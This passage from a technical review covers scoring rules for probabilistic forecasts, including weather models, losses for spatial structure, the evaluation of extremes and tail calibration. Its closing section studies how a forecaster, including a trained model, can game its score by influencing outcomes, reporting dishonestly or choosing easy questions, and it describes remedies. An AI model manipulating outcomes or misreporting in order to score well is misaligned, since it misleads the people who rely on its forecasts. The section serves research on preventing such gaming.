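*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a model can learn how places vary together even when its training score doesn't reward this. Its model, FGN, was trained on the fair CRPS with two ensemble members, computed separately for each place, height and variable and then averaged.

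FGN's random input is much more limited than that of AIFS-CRPS. For each member and step, the model draws one list of 32 random numbers and uses it in all its normalisation layers, with the same learned adjustments at every place. Changing one of the 32 numbers therefore alters the calculation everywhere, and it changes the forecast in similar ways at neighbouring places with similar weather. To make the forecasts for two neighbouring towns independent, the network would have to learn to respond to different random numbers in each. Learning one response that suits both is easier, and if the same storm threatens both towns, that response gives them related rainfall. Alet and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation and didn't compare noise lists of different sizes.

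To test the joint structure, the researchers took the average and the maximum of each member's map over regions from 120 km to 3,828 km across, and scored both with the CRPS. They also scored two quantities that depend on several of the model's outputs: wind speed, which combines an eastward and a northward component, and the difference between geopotential (a measure of how high a given air pressure lies) at two heights. They compared the model with GenCast, which is slower and learns the whole map jointly, using 56 members in each ensemble.

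| Quantity scored | FGN's average improvement in CRPS over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Single places and variables | 6.5% |
| Regional averages | 8.7% |
| Regional maxima | 7.5% |
| Wind speed near the ground | 4.8% |
| Geopotential difference | 7.8% |

Better forecasts at individual places must account for some of the improvement on regional quantities. But FGN's advantage grew for regional averages, when it should have shrunk if the model had badly misrepresented the dependence between places.

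The final stages of FGN's training could have rewarded joint structure indirectly, because the model forecast up to eight steps in a row, using its own output as the next input. An inconsistent map at one step leads to worse forecasts at single places later, which the CRPS does penalise. Alet and colleagues therefore also tested a version trained only on single steps, with one network instead of four and the same size and 12-hour step as GenCast. It still had a better CRPS than GenCast on more than 90% of targets and generally did better on the regional and combined quantities. The joint structure therefore doesn't depend on multi-step training, although that training helps.

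The score still doesn't reward correct correlations between places. Alet and colleagues point out that independent models, one for each place, could minimise every separate CRPS and have no spatial correlation. Even with shared noise, a network could use the same random number to make one town wet and its neighbour dry, and the score would be unchanged if each town's distribution were right. The good result depends on the architecture, so a developer who changes the noise or the network has to check it again.

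*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), which presents FGN's successor, acknowledges that training on separate scores lets the model score well with the wrong covariance. It reports visible artefacts and a bias in each member that extends across the whole globe. Such a bias can leave the CRPS unchanged. Suppose the forecast errors at 10,000 places are independent, each with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A model could add to each member a random shift of about 0.2 degrees, the same at every place, and reduce the local variation slightly to compensate. Every place would keep exactly the right distribution and the same CRPS, but the global average temperature would vary between members by 0.2 degrees instead of 0.02.

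### Too much detail at small scales

A *power spectrum* separates a map into waves of different lengths and gives the strength of each. Blurred maps have too little power at short wavelengths. Maps from models trained on the CRPS often have too much, especially for naturally smooth fields such as geopotential.

The first version of AIFS-CRPS had this fault. By day 12, the contour lines on its geopotential maps had become wiggly, and the excess had spread from small scales to larger ones. FGN's geopotential spectrum has a spike at a wavelength of around 100 km, close to the spacing of its internal mesh, and some of its humidity maps show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the mesh. *U-Cast* reports excess small-scale power in geopotential, temperature and wind, as well as artefacts near the poles.

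Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, describes a much smaller model with the same problem. Its members differ only through *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network. At day 10, the power spectra of temperature and humidity were within 2.5% of those of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. But for geopotential and wind near the ground, the members had 31% too much power at the smallest scales. The ratio of spread to error averaged 0.99, so checking individual places would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

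Such ripples barely affect the CRPS because they add so little to the uncertainty at any one place. Suppose the forecast uncertainty at a place has a standard deviation of 1, and the unpredictable small-scale ripples included in it should have a standard deviation of 0.01. If the model makes the ripples five times too large, they have 25 times the power they should have, but the expected CRPS rises by less than one part in a million.

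*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes the opposite fault, in which models trained on the CRPS under-represent small-scale energy. Both faults are possible because the score hardly constrains small scales, so the outcome depends on the rest of the design.

### Repairs to the architecture and the loss

Lang and colleagues' first fix for AIFS-CRPS kept the score and changed how the model updates the map. The model predicts a change and adds it to the current map, so to move a weather feature it must cancel the feature exactly at its old position. Any error leaves a trace that carries over into the next step. They therefore smoothed the current map to a grid of about 300 km before adding the change, so the model had to generate the fine detail again at each step. The spectra then stayed stable, with a slight excess at small scales.

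The *multi-scale loss* of 2025 changes the score instead. It splits each map into a smoothed version and the remaining detail, computes the almost fair CRPS at every place for both parts, and adds the results. A smoothed value is an average over many places, so its distribution depends on how those places vary together. In the two-town example, the smoothed value is the average of the towns and the detail is each town's difference from that average. The combined score is 4.5 mm for the correct forecast and 5.31 mm for the independent one, so it now differs between them.

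To test this loss, Lang and colleagues smoothed over roughly 240 km, gave the two parts equal weight, and introduced the loss after the first stage of training. They compared eight-member forecasts for every day of 2019 with those of a model trained entirely on the ordinary loss. The two models had almost identical CRPS, but the geopotential spectrum of the model trained with the new loss was much closer to ERA5's, though some difference remained at the smallest scales. The new loss added very little computation. In the wave experiment, a three-scale version of the loss was lowest at the correct wavelength.

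Other fixes score the waves directly. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, trained a climate model on the CRPS plus a *spectral energy score*, which applies the energy score to the strength and position of each wave. At wavelengths of roughly 220 to 400 km, the model's precipitation had 86% of the power in its target data, compared with 36% for its predecessor, which was trained on squared error. The new model also had a different architecture and a daily time step, so the loss doesn't account for all of the gain.

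In July 2026, Lang and colleagues published a direct comparison of such losses. The table describes the main additions they tested, with "neighbours" meaning the 16 nearest grid points.

| Loss | What it compares with the outcome | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-scale CRPS | Smoothed values and remaining detail at each place | Dependence that leaves both distributions unchanged |
| Graph energy score | Each place together with its neighbours | Dependence over longer distances |
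| Graph variogram score | The average size of differences between neighbours | The overall level, and which place is higher |
| Edge CRPS | Each difference between neighbours, with its sign | The overall level |
| Spectral energy score | The strength and position of each wave | How different waves vary together |
| Spectral magnitude CRPS | The strength of each wave | Where the wave's peaks are |

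Their first experiment compared the forecast skill of three models on a 110 km grid that differed only in their training loss. One was trained on the almost fair CRPS, one on the energy score of the whole map, and one on the graph energy score plus a small weight on the whole-map energy score. This combination is strictly proper because the whole-map score covers the long-range dependence that the graph score misses. Outside the tropics, the three models were about equally skilful. In the tropics, the model trained on the combination did best, and the one trained on the whole-map score alone did somewhat worse than the other two.

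The second experiment trained smaller models with twelve losses and compared their power spectra. The ordinary CRPS constrained small scales poorly, and the whole-map energy score did no better, as the example with many pairs of towns would suggest. Every loss that treated different scales separately gave more realistic spectra.

The weights on different scales mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. At first, the spectral losses improved small scales less than the multi-scale losses. But the multi-scale losses also had weights adjusted for the low small-scale variability of geopotential and pressure. When Lang and colleagues gave the spectral losses similar weights, the two groups produced similar spectra. The edge CRPS and the spectral magnitude CRPS did slightly better for most variables, and some losses overcorrected, leaving too little small-scale variation early in the forecast.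 These were small models trained briefly on a coarse grid, so the ranking could change at full scale.

For a new model, the multi-scale CRPS is the easiest of these to recommend. It uses the score the developer already has, adds little computation, and did not reduce forecast skill in a test at full resolution.

### Weights across variables

Averaging over variables also requires weights, because temperature, wind and humidity have different units. Developers usually standardise each variable, then choose weights by judgement. A model that forecasts every distribution perfectly has the best score with any positive weights. For an imperfect model, the weights determine which errors training reduces first.

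AIFS-CRPS weights the loss at each level of the atmosphere in proportion to air pressure, so the 50 hPa level, about 20 km up, counts for a twentieth as much as the level near the ground. Its forecasts were worse than the physics-based ensemble's at 100 hPa and higher altitudes, where the weights are small. The problem was more pronounced in the 30 km version than in the 110 km version, for which Lang and colleagues had set a minimum weight of 0.2. In FGN, the honeycomb pattern tends to appear in variables with small weights.

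Changing the weights can help even with a variable that already scores well. In the last stage of training Sonny-ENS, Cheon raised the weight on winds near the ground from 0.1 to 1.0. Keeping it at 0.1 made the CRPS averaged over six variables 0.6% worse. A good average can hide a poor forecast of a variable with a low weight, so developers can compare the model with a baseline on each variable separately.

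### Models in daily use

ECMWF put a version of AIFS-CRPS into operation on 1 July 2025 as AIFS ENS, with 51 members (ECMWF, 2025). Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that it improved on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25%, with better scores throughout most of the upper air and for temperature near the ground. It was worse for wind near the ground and temperature at 100 hPa. It was also over-dispersive for several variables, probably because it started from the same perturbed initial conditions as the physics-based ensemble, which has larger errors.

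On 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced it with a second version that trains on the multi-scale loss and no longer smooths the current map. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, say that the changes reduced artefacts and improved the structure of the forecasts at different scales. The upgrade also changed the network's connections and imposed physical limits, such as no negative rainfall, so the loss may explain only part of the improvement.

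Google's WeatherNext 3 also runs operationally, issuing a new 64-member forecast every hour. It was still trained on the CRPS of each place, variable and time separately. Google reports that its precipitation forecasts have a CRPS up to 50% lower than those of physics-based models, measured against satellite estimates. Unlike the physics-based models, WeatherNext 3 was trained on those estimates, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

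In Cheon's evaluation on common data, Sonny-ENS had a lower CRPS in 2022 than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time. Its average CRPS over the main variables was 8.3% lower, although its training used only 2.7 chip-days of computing, mostly on two older graphics chips. The operational version of FGN had a CRPS about 6% lower than that of Sonny-ENS, and so roughly 14% lower than that of the physics-based ensemble. These scores are all averages over separate places, so they provide little evidence about joint structure.

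### Three checks

The power spectrum of individual ensemble members should match that of the observed weather at every lead time. The ensemble mean is unsuitable for this check because averaging different possibilities should produce a smooth map. Plotting the ratio of the two spectra for each variable can reveal excess power at small scales, which may otherwise be invisible next to the much larger power at long wavelengths.

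A correct spectrum doesn't guarantee correct dependence, because it doesn't show where the waves are, and much of it comes from weather that all the members agree on. Subtracting one member from another removes the weather they agree on and leaves the uncertain part. In a reliable ensemble, the outcome behaves like another member, so this difference should have the same average spectrum as the difference between a member and the outcome.

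**Differences between places.** The CRPS can also score the difference between two places, calculated within each ensemble member. For neighbours, this is a more sensitive check of the forecast correlation than scoring their total. Suppose two places have the same uncertainty and a true correlation of 0.9, but the model gives them a correlation of 0.8. The spread of their total is then less than 3% too small, while the spread of their difference is 41% too large.

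The same idea works for pairs of variables. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* checks whether upper-air winds in the forecasts follow the pressure pattern as closely as they do in reality. The wind differs from the expected wind by more than 15 m/s in 1.0% of cases in ERA5, and in 0.7% to 1.4% of cases in the ensembles trained on probabilistic scores. The paper also uses the energy score across variables at each place and the variogram score across places. It notes that both scores are computed at a single lead time, so they can't show whether a member's weather develops realistically from one day to the next.

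**Regional and longer-term totals.** The best check for larger areas is to add up or average each member's values and score the results. This reveals errors that are small at each place but shared by many, such as the global bias in WeatherNext 3's members. Totals over time matter too. In weather forecasts, the spread of McGibbon and colleagues' climate model was within 4% of its error from the third day onward. But in long simulations, its global average temperature varied too little from year to year, and the observed value often fell well outside the range of the members.

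Scoring regional averages instead of single places can also reverse the ranking of models. For the record heat in England and northern France in July 2022, Cheon scored forecasts of the region's average temperature, issued one to five days ahead. The physics-based ensemble had a CRPS of 0.33 degrees, compared with 0.50 for Sonny-ENS and 0.52 for FGN, although both AI models have a better average CRPS at single places. This was one event, and forecasts that were too cool would give the same result even if they represented the dependence between places correctly. A user who needs regional averages should therefore compare the models on many of them before choosing one.

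## Rare and extreme outcomes

Floods, record heat and market crashes make up a tiny share of the cases in an average score, but they often matter most to the people who use the forecasts. A model can leave such events out of its forecasts entirely and its average CRPS will barely get worse.

### What it costs to ignore a disaster

Suppose outcomes usually follow a distribution F, but with probability ε they come from another distribution H, far out in the tail. The true distribution is then G = (1 − ε)F + εH. A forecaster who overlooks the rare part and reports F is off by F − G = ε(F − H) at each threshold. The expected CRPS exceeds the best possible score by the integral of the squared gap, which is

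ε² ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz

The expected penalty for ignoring a rare event is proportional to the square of its probability. If the event becomes ten times rarer, the penalty becomes a hundred times smaller, but the event still happens to unprepared users a tenth as often as before.

For example, suppose the outcome is drawn from a standard normal distribution 99% of the time and from a normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 1 the rest of the time. The integral of the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions is 18.9. Multiplying it by the square of the 1% probability shows that ignoring the second part worsens the expected score by 0.0019, about a quarter of one percent of the best possible score of 0.751. Misplacing the centre of the ordinary outcomes by 0.08 standard deviations would worsen it by about the same amount. Under the log score, ignoring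 the second part adds about 1.9 nats (the unit of the log score with natural logarithms) to the best possible score of 1.5, more than doubling it.

In the 99% of cases that are ordinary, the forecaster who ignores the disaster scores slightly better than the correct one, by 0.0019 on average, because the correct forecast puts some probability on values that don't occur. When the disaster happens, the forecaster who ignored it scores 0.38 worse. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,700 independent cases, including about 17 disasters, whereas under the log score one disaster is enough to distinguish the two forecasters.

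The log score is much less sensitive to the opposite mistake. If the outcome is always standard normal and a forecaster assigns a 1% chance to values around 20, the CRPS again rises by 0.0019, because swapping forecast and truth leaves the Cramér distance unchanged. The log score rises by only 0.01.

### The theorem about tails

Any proper score can miss some errors in the tail. Two distributions are *tail equivalent* if they have the same upper limit and the ratio of their probabilities of exceeding z approaches a positive, finite number as z approaches that limit. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that a forecast that is not tail equivalent to the true distribution can still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. The theorem assumes that mixtures of permitted distributions are also permitted, that expected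 scores are finite, and that some permitted distribution has a heavier tail than the true one.

The proof mixes a small share of the heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. The heavier tail dominates at high enough thresholds however small the share is, but the expected score approaches the best possible value as the share shrinks. The same argument applies to the *extreme value index*, which describes how slowly the probability of very large values declines. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, had already proved the result for the CRPS, including versions that give more weight to high thresholds.

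It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) reply that Taillardat and colleagues' construction changes the distribution only beyond some point, which may be higher than any value anyone will observe. They add that statisticians regularly use proper scores, such as the log score, to fit tails successfully. Brehmer and Strokorb themselves note that users usually need something less extreme than the limiting behaviour of the tail, such as a high quantile, which scores handle better. For levels that outcomes sometimes reach, the squared probability is the more serious problem.

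An average score also doesn't show whether a forecast's tail is too light or too heavy. Taillardat and colleagues give a formula for the average CRPS when forecast and truth both belong to the Pareto family, which has heavy tails. In one of their settings, outcomes exceed a level of about 10 once in a thousand cases. By their formula, a forecaster who puts this level at 4 and another who puts it at 21 can both average 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the correct forecast. The score shows that both are wrong but not which one underestimates the danger, which a user choosing between them would need to know.

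### Scoring only the disasters

If extremes hardly affect the average, it seems natural to score the forecasts only on the cases where an extreme occurred. The public tends to judge forecasters this way. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, mention the economists whom newspapers celebrated for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, and the Italian scientists whom a court convicted in 2012 for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake. (Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.)

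But this rewards forecasters who always predict a disaster. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the outcome is the sum of a signal with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. One forecaster knows the signal, another always gives the overall distribution of outcomes, and an "extremist" knows the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table shows their average scores over 10,000 cases. The middle column uses only outcomes above 1.64, the highest 5%. The next subsection explains the last column.

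| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the signal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Gives the overall distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the incentive to exaggerate the probability of a disaster. If people check forecasts only after a disaster happens, a forecaster who exaggerates its probability looks good when it happens and faces no penalty otherwise.

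More generally, multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome makes it improper, just as dividing by the outcome does. If g is the true density, the best report is a density proportional to w(y)g(y). If the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the best report puts no probability below the threshold. The effect is weaker when the signal is strong. In the simulation, the forecaster who knows the signal scores best even on the extreme cases if the noise is small enough.

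The same distortion affects training. Wessel and colleagues tested a weighting that other researchers had proposed for forecasts of a single value. They multiplied each case's CRPS by a weight that grows with the observed wind speed and levels off at the 90th percentile. On test cases above that level, the model trained this way had a 26% better CRPS than a model trained on the plain CRPS. But its Brier score for whether the wind would exceed the level was 18% worse, because it predicted strong winds far too often. Repeating extreme cases in the training data has a similar effect.

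Selecting cases by the *forecast* is safe. For example, one can evaluate a model on all the days when it gave at least a 10% chance of a storm, whether or not the storm came. The best way to compare two models is to score both on every day when either gave at least that chance.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so it can emphasise extremes by giving high thresholds more weight. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* is

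twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where w(z) is never negative. Matheson and Winkler's original score already allowed such weights, and Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proposed them for comparing forecasts of extremes. The score remains proper because the Brier score is proper at each threshold and the weights don't depend on the outcome. By the same calculation as for the plain CRPS, a wrong forecast costs an extra ∫ w(z)(F(z) − G(z))² dz on average, which is never negative.

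The simplest weight is 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it. To apply it to an ensemble, one raises any member or outcome below t to t, then computes the CRPS as usual. For members 3, 4 and 8, outcome 5 and t = 6, the members become 6, 6 and 8, the outcome becomes 6, and the score is 0.222. The score penalizes the member at 8 even though the outcome wasn't extreme. This penalty for false alarms is why the extremist comes last again in the final column of the table.

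With this weight the score is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts that agree above t and differ below it get the same score. A weight that is positive everywhere avoids this. The plain CRPS penalizes forecasts that are too narrow less than ones that are too wide by the same factor. Weighting can change this, and Buchweitz and colleagues note that the weight then determines which error is penalized less.

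Weighting solves only a small part of the problem. In the disaster example with t = 10, ignoring the disaster raises the threshold-weighted score by about 1%, compared with 0.25% for the plain CRPS, and the number of cases needed to detect the mistake falls only from about 1,700 to 1,600. The weight removes the ordinary outcomes from the score, but the Brier score at each remaining threshold still penalises the squared error in a small probability.

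Lerch and colleagues found something similar when they tested how often each score could distinguish the true standard normal distribution from a heavier-tailed forecast with the same variance. As they lowered the threshold, they enlarged the sample so that about five outcomes always fell in the lower tail. For thresholds far out in the tail, tests based on the plain log score detected the difference much more often than tests based on any weighted score. This setting favours the log score, since one of the two forecasts was exactly right, but the result shows that weighting a score doesn't automatically make a test more sensitive.

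If missing a rare event is the main concern, one can add a log score for whether the outcome exceeds t. The sum of two proper scores is also proper. If the true probability is 1% and the model gives 0.1%, the expected Brier score for this event is 0.8% worse than the best possible, while the expected log score is 25% worse.

### Training on the weighted score

Weighting has a stronger effect in training than in evaluation. A model with limited flexibility can't fit well at every threshold, so the weights determine where it fits best.

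Wessel and colleagues showed this with 1,000 values from a mixture of a normal distribution and a heavy-tailed one. They tried to estimate the centre of the normal part and the heaviness of the tail together. With the plain CRPS, they could locate the centre precisely but couldn't identify the heaviness of the tail. With the CRPS weighted to thresholds above the 90th percentile, the reverse was true.

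They then trained regressions to correct two-day wind forecasts at 124 stations in the United Kingdom, using an 18-member ensemble as input. Training on the threshold-weighted CRPS, with the threshold at the 80th percentile of wind speed, improved that score by about 0.8% on average compared with training on the plain CRPS. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the improvement was about 1.3%, but the plain CRPS worsened by 3.64% with a truncated normal distribution and by 2.85% with a truncated logistic.

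Two compromises reduced this loss. One was to train on a combined score,

CRPS + γ × twCRPS

which is a threshold-weighted CRPS with weight 1 below t and 1 + γ above it. With γ = 20, the truncated normal model kept nearly all of the improvement in the tail, and its overall loss fell from 3.64% to 1.58%. The other was to train two models, one on each score, and average their distributions. With 60% of the weight on the plain model, the average kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. Averaging has the advantage that one can change the balance later without retraining.

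The gains also required a lot of data. Models trained on a single station showed little benefit, and the 90th percentile required more stations than the 80th. When there are few exceedances, the regression can fit chance features of those storms.

A more flexible model may avoid the trade-off. In *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025) corrected two-day wind forecasts at Dutch weather stations with linear regressions and with convolutional neural networks, which can take a map of the forecast wind around each station as input. They compared the models by their Brier scores at each wind speed. A linear model trained only on thresholds above 12 m/s scored up to 20% better above 15 m/s, but about 50% worse at some lower speeds.

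For the neural networks, Hakvoort and colleagues tuned a smooth weight to balance the plain CRPS against the threshold-weighted one. The best version matched the ordinary networks up to 12 m/s and beat them at higher speeds. Its weight rose only from about 1.2 in calm conditions to 1.9 at 20 m/s, while one of the weights they chose for the linear models rose about fiftyfold. The networks' weight barely changed a linear model, so each type of model needs its own tuning.

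Above 17 m/s, the linear model trained only on high thresholds was still the best. There is little evidence at such speeds, because only 1% of the training observations exceeded 15.4 m/s. These experiments corrected existing forecasts at individual stations. A global weather model has far more parameters and many more outputs to trade off, so the size of the gains and losses could be quite different.

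A weight of zero below t also causes a problem for models that train on samples, because moving a member that lies below t doesn't change the score. When an extreme occurs and every member is below t, the weighted score is poor but its gradient is zero. This may partly explain why Wessel and colleagues found training on samples slower and much less robust than training on closed formulas. Adding the plain CRPS to the weighted score restores the gradient.

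### Calibration in the tail

A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and badly calibrated for extremes. In an example from *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), the outcome is uniform between 0 and 1, and the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between a uniform forecast on −1 to 1 and one on 0 to 2. The first forecast is always too low and the second too high, but these errors cancel and the calibration histogram is flat. However, the forecasts give outcomes above 0.9 an average probability of 30%, while such outcomes occur only 10% of the time.

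Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, define a forecaster as *tail calibrated* at a threshold t if two conditions hold. Outcomes must exceed t as often as the forecasts say on average:

P(Y > t) = E[1 − F(t)]

And when an outcome does exceed t, it must exceed it by the right amount. For those cases, one computes

(F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

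which is the forecast probability of a value between t and the outcome, given that t is exceeded. These values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the extremes are larger than the forecasts allow for.

Both conditions are easy to check. The frequency check compares the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t, taken over all cases, with the number of exceedances. The size check uses a histogram of the values above. In the disaster example, the forecaster who ignores the disaster expects essentially no outcomes above 10, so the first one exposes the mistake. About 300 cases give a 95% chance of seeing at least one, far fewer than the 1,700 needed with the average CRPS.

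Wessel and colleagues (2025) applied these checks to three kinds of models for British wind speeds: simple regressions, neural networks that output the parameters of a distribution, and generative networks that output samples. None was tail calibrated, so greater flexibility alone was not enough. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training score improved forecasts of extremes but worsened calibration for ordinary winds. In the 2024 experiments, training on the threshold-weighted CRPS also improved tail calibration, mostly at levels above the training threshold. When the training data came from only a few stations, calibration usually improved even though the weighted score did not.

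### Setting up the training and the test

The people who will use the forecast should choose a threshold that matters to their decisions, such as the wind speed at which a crane must stop working. They should choose it before anyone sees the test outcomes, because the ranking of imperfect models can depend on the threshold, and someone could otherwise pick one that favours a particular model. In one of Taillardat and colleagues' simulations, a forecaster who always gives the overall distribution scores better than one who exaggerates every forecast by half, but only for thresholds above roughly the 96th percentile.

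For training, the safest starting point is the plain CRPS plus γ times the threshold-weighted CRPS. The developer can try several values of γ on validation data and choose the one that most improves the tail with an acceptable overall loss. Including γ = 0 is useful because the weighted score may not help when there is little data. If the model covers places with very different climates, the threshold can be a percentile of each place's outcomes instead of a fixed value, so that every place contributes some exceedances.

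The final test on held-out data should include the plain CRPS, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the two tail-calibration checks. The calibration checks can't replace the scores, because a model that gives the same forecast every day, the overall distribution of outcomes, passes both checks.

The number of independent exceedances limits how precise the checks can be. With 100 exceedances, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 10% of its value, and collecting that many at a rate of 1% takes about 10,000 independent cases. Exceedances at many stations during the same storm count as little more than one independent exceedance. If the test period contains only four independent exceedances, the true expected number could be from about 1 to 10. Testing at a lower threshold makes the check more precise, but the model may still be wrong at more extreme values.

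## When the forecaster can affect the outcome, the record or the payoff

The proof that the CRPS rewards honest forecasts assumes that the forecast doesn't change the outcome, that the record of the outcome is correct, and that the forecaster's payoff is proportional to the score. But forecasts of markets and epidemics can change the outcome, imperfect measurements make the record wrong, and most contests don't reward forecasters in proportion to their scores. A forecaster who sees the answers or chooses the questions can also get a good score without forecasting well.

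### Forecasts that change the outcome

An honest normal forecast has an expected score of σ/√π, where σ is the outcome's own spread. A forecaster who can halve σ from 1 to 0.5 improves the expected score from 0.564 to 0.282. With σ at 1, correcting a forecast whose spread is half what it should be gains only 0.046, about a sixth as much. The larger gain comes from the uncertainty term, which forecasters normally can't change, so a forecaster with influence has a strong incentive to make the outcome more predictable.

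A forecaster who can influence the outcome may also score best by reporting dishonestly. Suppose traders react to a published forecast of a share price, so that the actual spread always ends up halfway between 1 and the reported spread. The only honest report is a spread of 1, which has an average score of 0.564. Reporting 0.13 reduces the actual spread to 0.56 and gives the lowest average score, 0.389, even though the forecast's 90% intervals contain the outcome only 29% of the time.

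Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied this problem for forecasts over a finite set of outcomes. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it still gives the right probabilities after people have reacted to it. They show that, for every strictly proper score, some other report can score better than the fixed point, even when there is only one fixed point and the forecast's effect on the outcome is dampened. If the reaction to forecasts is drawn at random from a smooth family, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly zero.

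Suppose a forecast of a yes/no event is scored with the Brier score, 40% is the only fixed point, and moving the report by one percentage point moves the true probability by 0.3 points in the same direction. The report with the best expected score is 32.5%, which makes the true probability 37.75%. The gap between the two is 0.3 times the report's distance from 50%. If each point instead moves the true probability by 0.5 points, the best report is 0%, and the event then has a 20% chance of happening.

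Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, in which the true probabilities depended linearly on the report. The best-scoring report's error, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences from the true probabilities, averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the worlds. These are toy models, so the figures can't be used to predict the error in any real market.

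A different score can't solve the problem in general. For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scores that keep the error as small as desired, but these scores weight errors very unevenly. With an influence of 0.5 and an error limit of 0.01, their construction penalizes a mistake near a probability of two thirds about 360 times as heavily as one near a half. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for a given strength of influence.

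### Removing the incentive to influence

The simplest remedy is to train on outcomes that the model's forecasts couldn't have influenced, such as historical data or cases in which nobody saw the forecast. Developers can also retrain repeatedly on new outcomes, treating them as if the forecasts hadn't affected them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions this leads to a fixed point, though not necessarily a desirable one. In their example of a newspaper that forecasts the probability of a bank run, 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points because readers react to the forecast by withdrawing their money or leaving it in.

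Training on historical data removes the direct incentive to influence outcomes but may not be enough. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that a model could learn to search for the best-scoring forecast and continue to do so after deployment, when its forecasts can affect outcomes. Selection can also reward influence, because a developer who deploys several models and keeps the one with the best live CRPS may keep the one that made its outcomes easiest to predict. Withholding forecasts at random and comparing outcomes with and without them can reveal such effects. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses interventions to test for such influence.

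If a forecast affects the outcome only through people's response to it, the forecaster can give a separate forecast for each response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses Covid-19 as an example. A forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing and many cases. No single forecast can be right in this simplified example, but the forecaster can correctly predict few cases with distancing and many without it.

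Conditional forecasts, however, create a new opportunity for manipulation. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) in which a project has a 50% chance of success under one plan and 25% under another, and the manager picks the plan with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the first plan and an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who claims that the first plan has only a 20% chance gets a better expected score of 0.19, because the manager chooses the second plan, and the lie goes undetected because the first is never tried.

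One solution is to subtract an estimate of how unpredictable the outcomes were. If n independent outcomes follow the same forecast under the same conditions, Boeken and colleagues' method for the CRPS becomes

average CRPS − ½ × average distance between different outcomes

For the ensemble 3, 4, 8 and the outcomes 5 and 7, the average CRPS is 1.222 and half the distance between the outcomes is 1, so the difference is 0.222. On average, this difference equals the Cramér distance between the forecast and the true distribution. In the share-price example, that distance is zero for the honest report and 0.071 for the report of 0.13, so the incentive to manipulate disappears. The method needs at least two outcomes under each condition that occurs, so it can't be used for one-off events such as an election.

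Another option is to choose the response at random and divide each score by the probability of choosing that response. Every conditional forecast then affects the expected score, but this method requires knowing the probabilities and occasionally choosing a bad response. Hudson notes that decision-makers often can't commit to choosing a harmful response even rarely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to the scoring of yes/no forecasts and constructs scores that discourage manipulation.

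Hudson's own remedy is to have two or more forecasters compete, with each receiving its own score minus the average score of the others. Making the outcome more predictable raises all their scores equally, so it doesn't increase any forecaster's reward. Hudson proves that, under suitable rules for combining the forecasts, in every equilibrium the forecasts for the decision-maker's preferred action are honest and the decision-maker takes that action. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

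In Hudson's experiments, neural networks forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user chose actions according to the forecasts. Ordinary training made the forecasts most accurate for the actions the user chose. Average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first but then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Competitive training kept improving both average accuracy and the user's results, and it also reduced manipulation by networks that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson hasn't tested the method on real-world data.

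GRPO subtracts the group mean, which is the same calculation up to a constant factor. It should therefore remove much of the incentive to influence the outcome when all rollouts for a question are scored on one shared outcome, but it won't if each rollout goes to a different user and produces its own outcome.

### Choosing easy questions

A forecaster who can't make outcomes more predictable may still be able to skip questions whose outcomes are volatile. If two questions have true spreads of 0.5 and 2, an honest forecaster's average CRPS is 0.705 after answering both and 0.282 after answering only the first.

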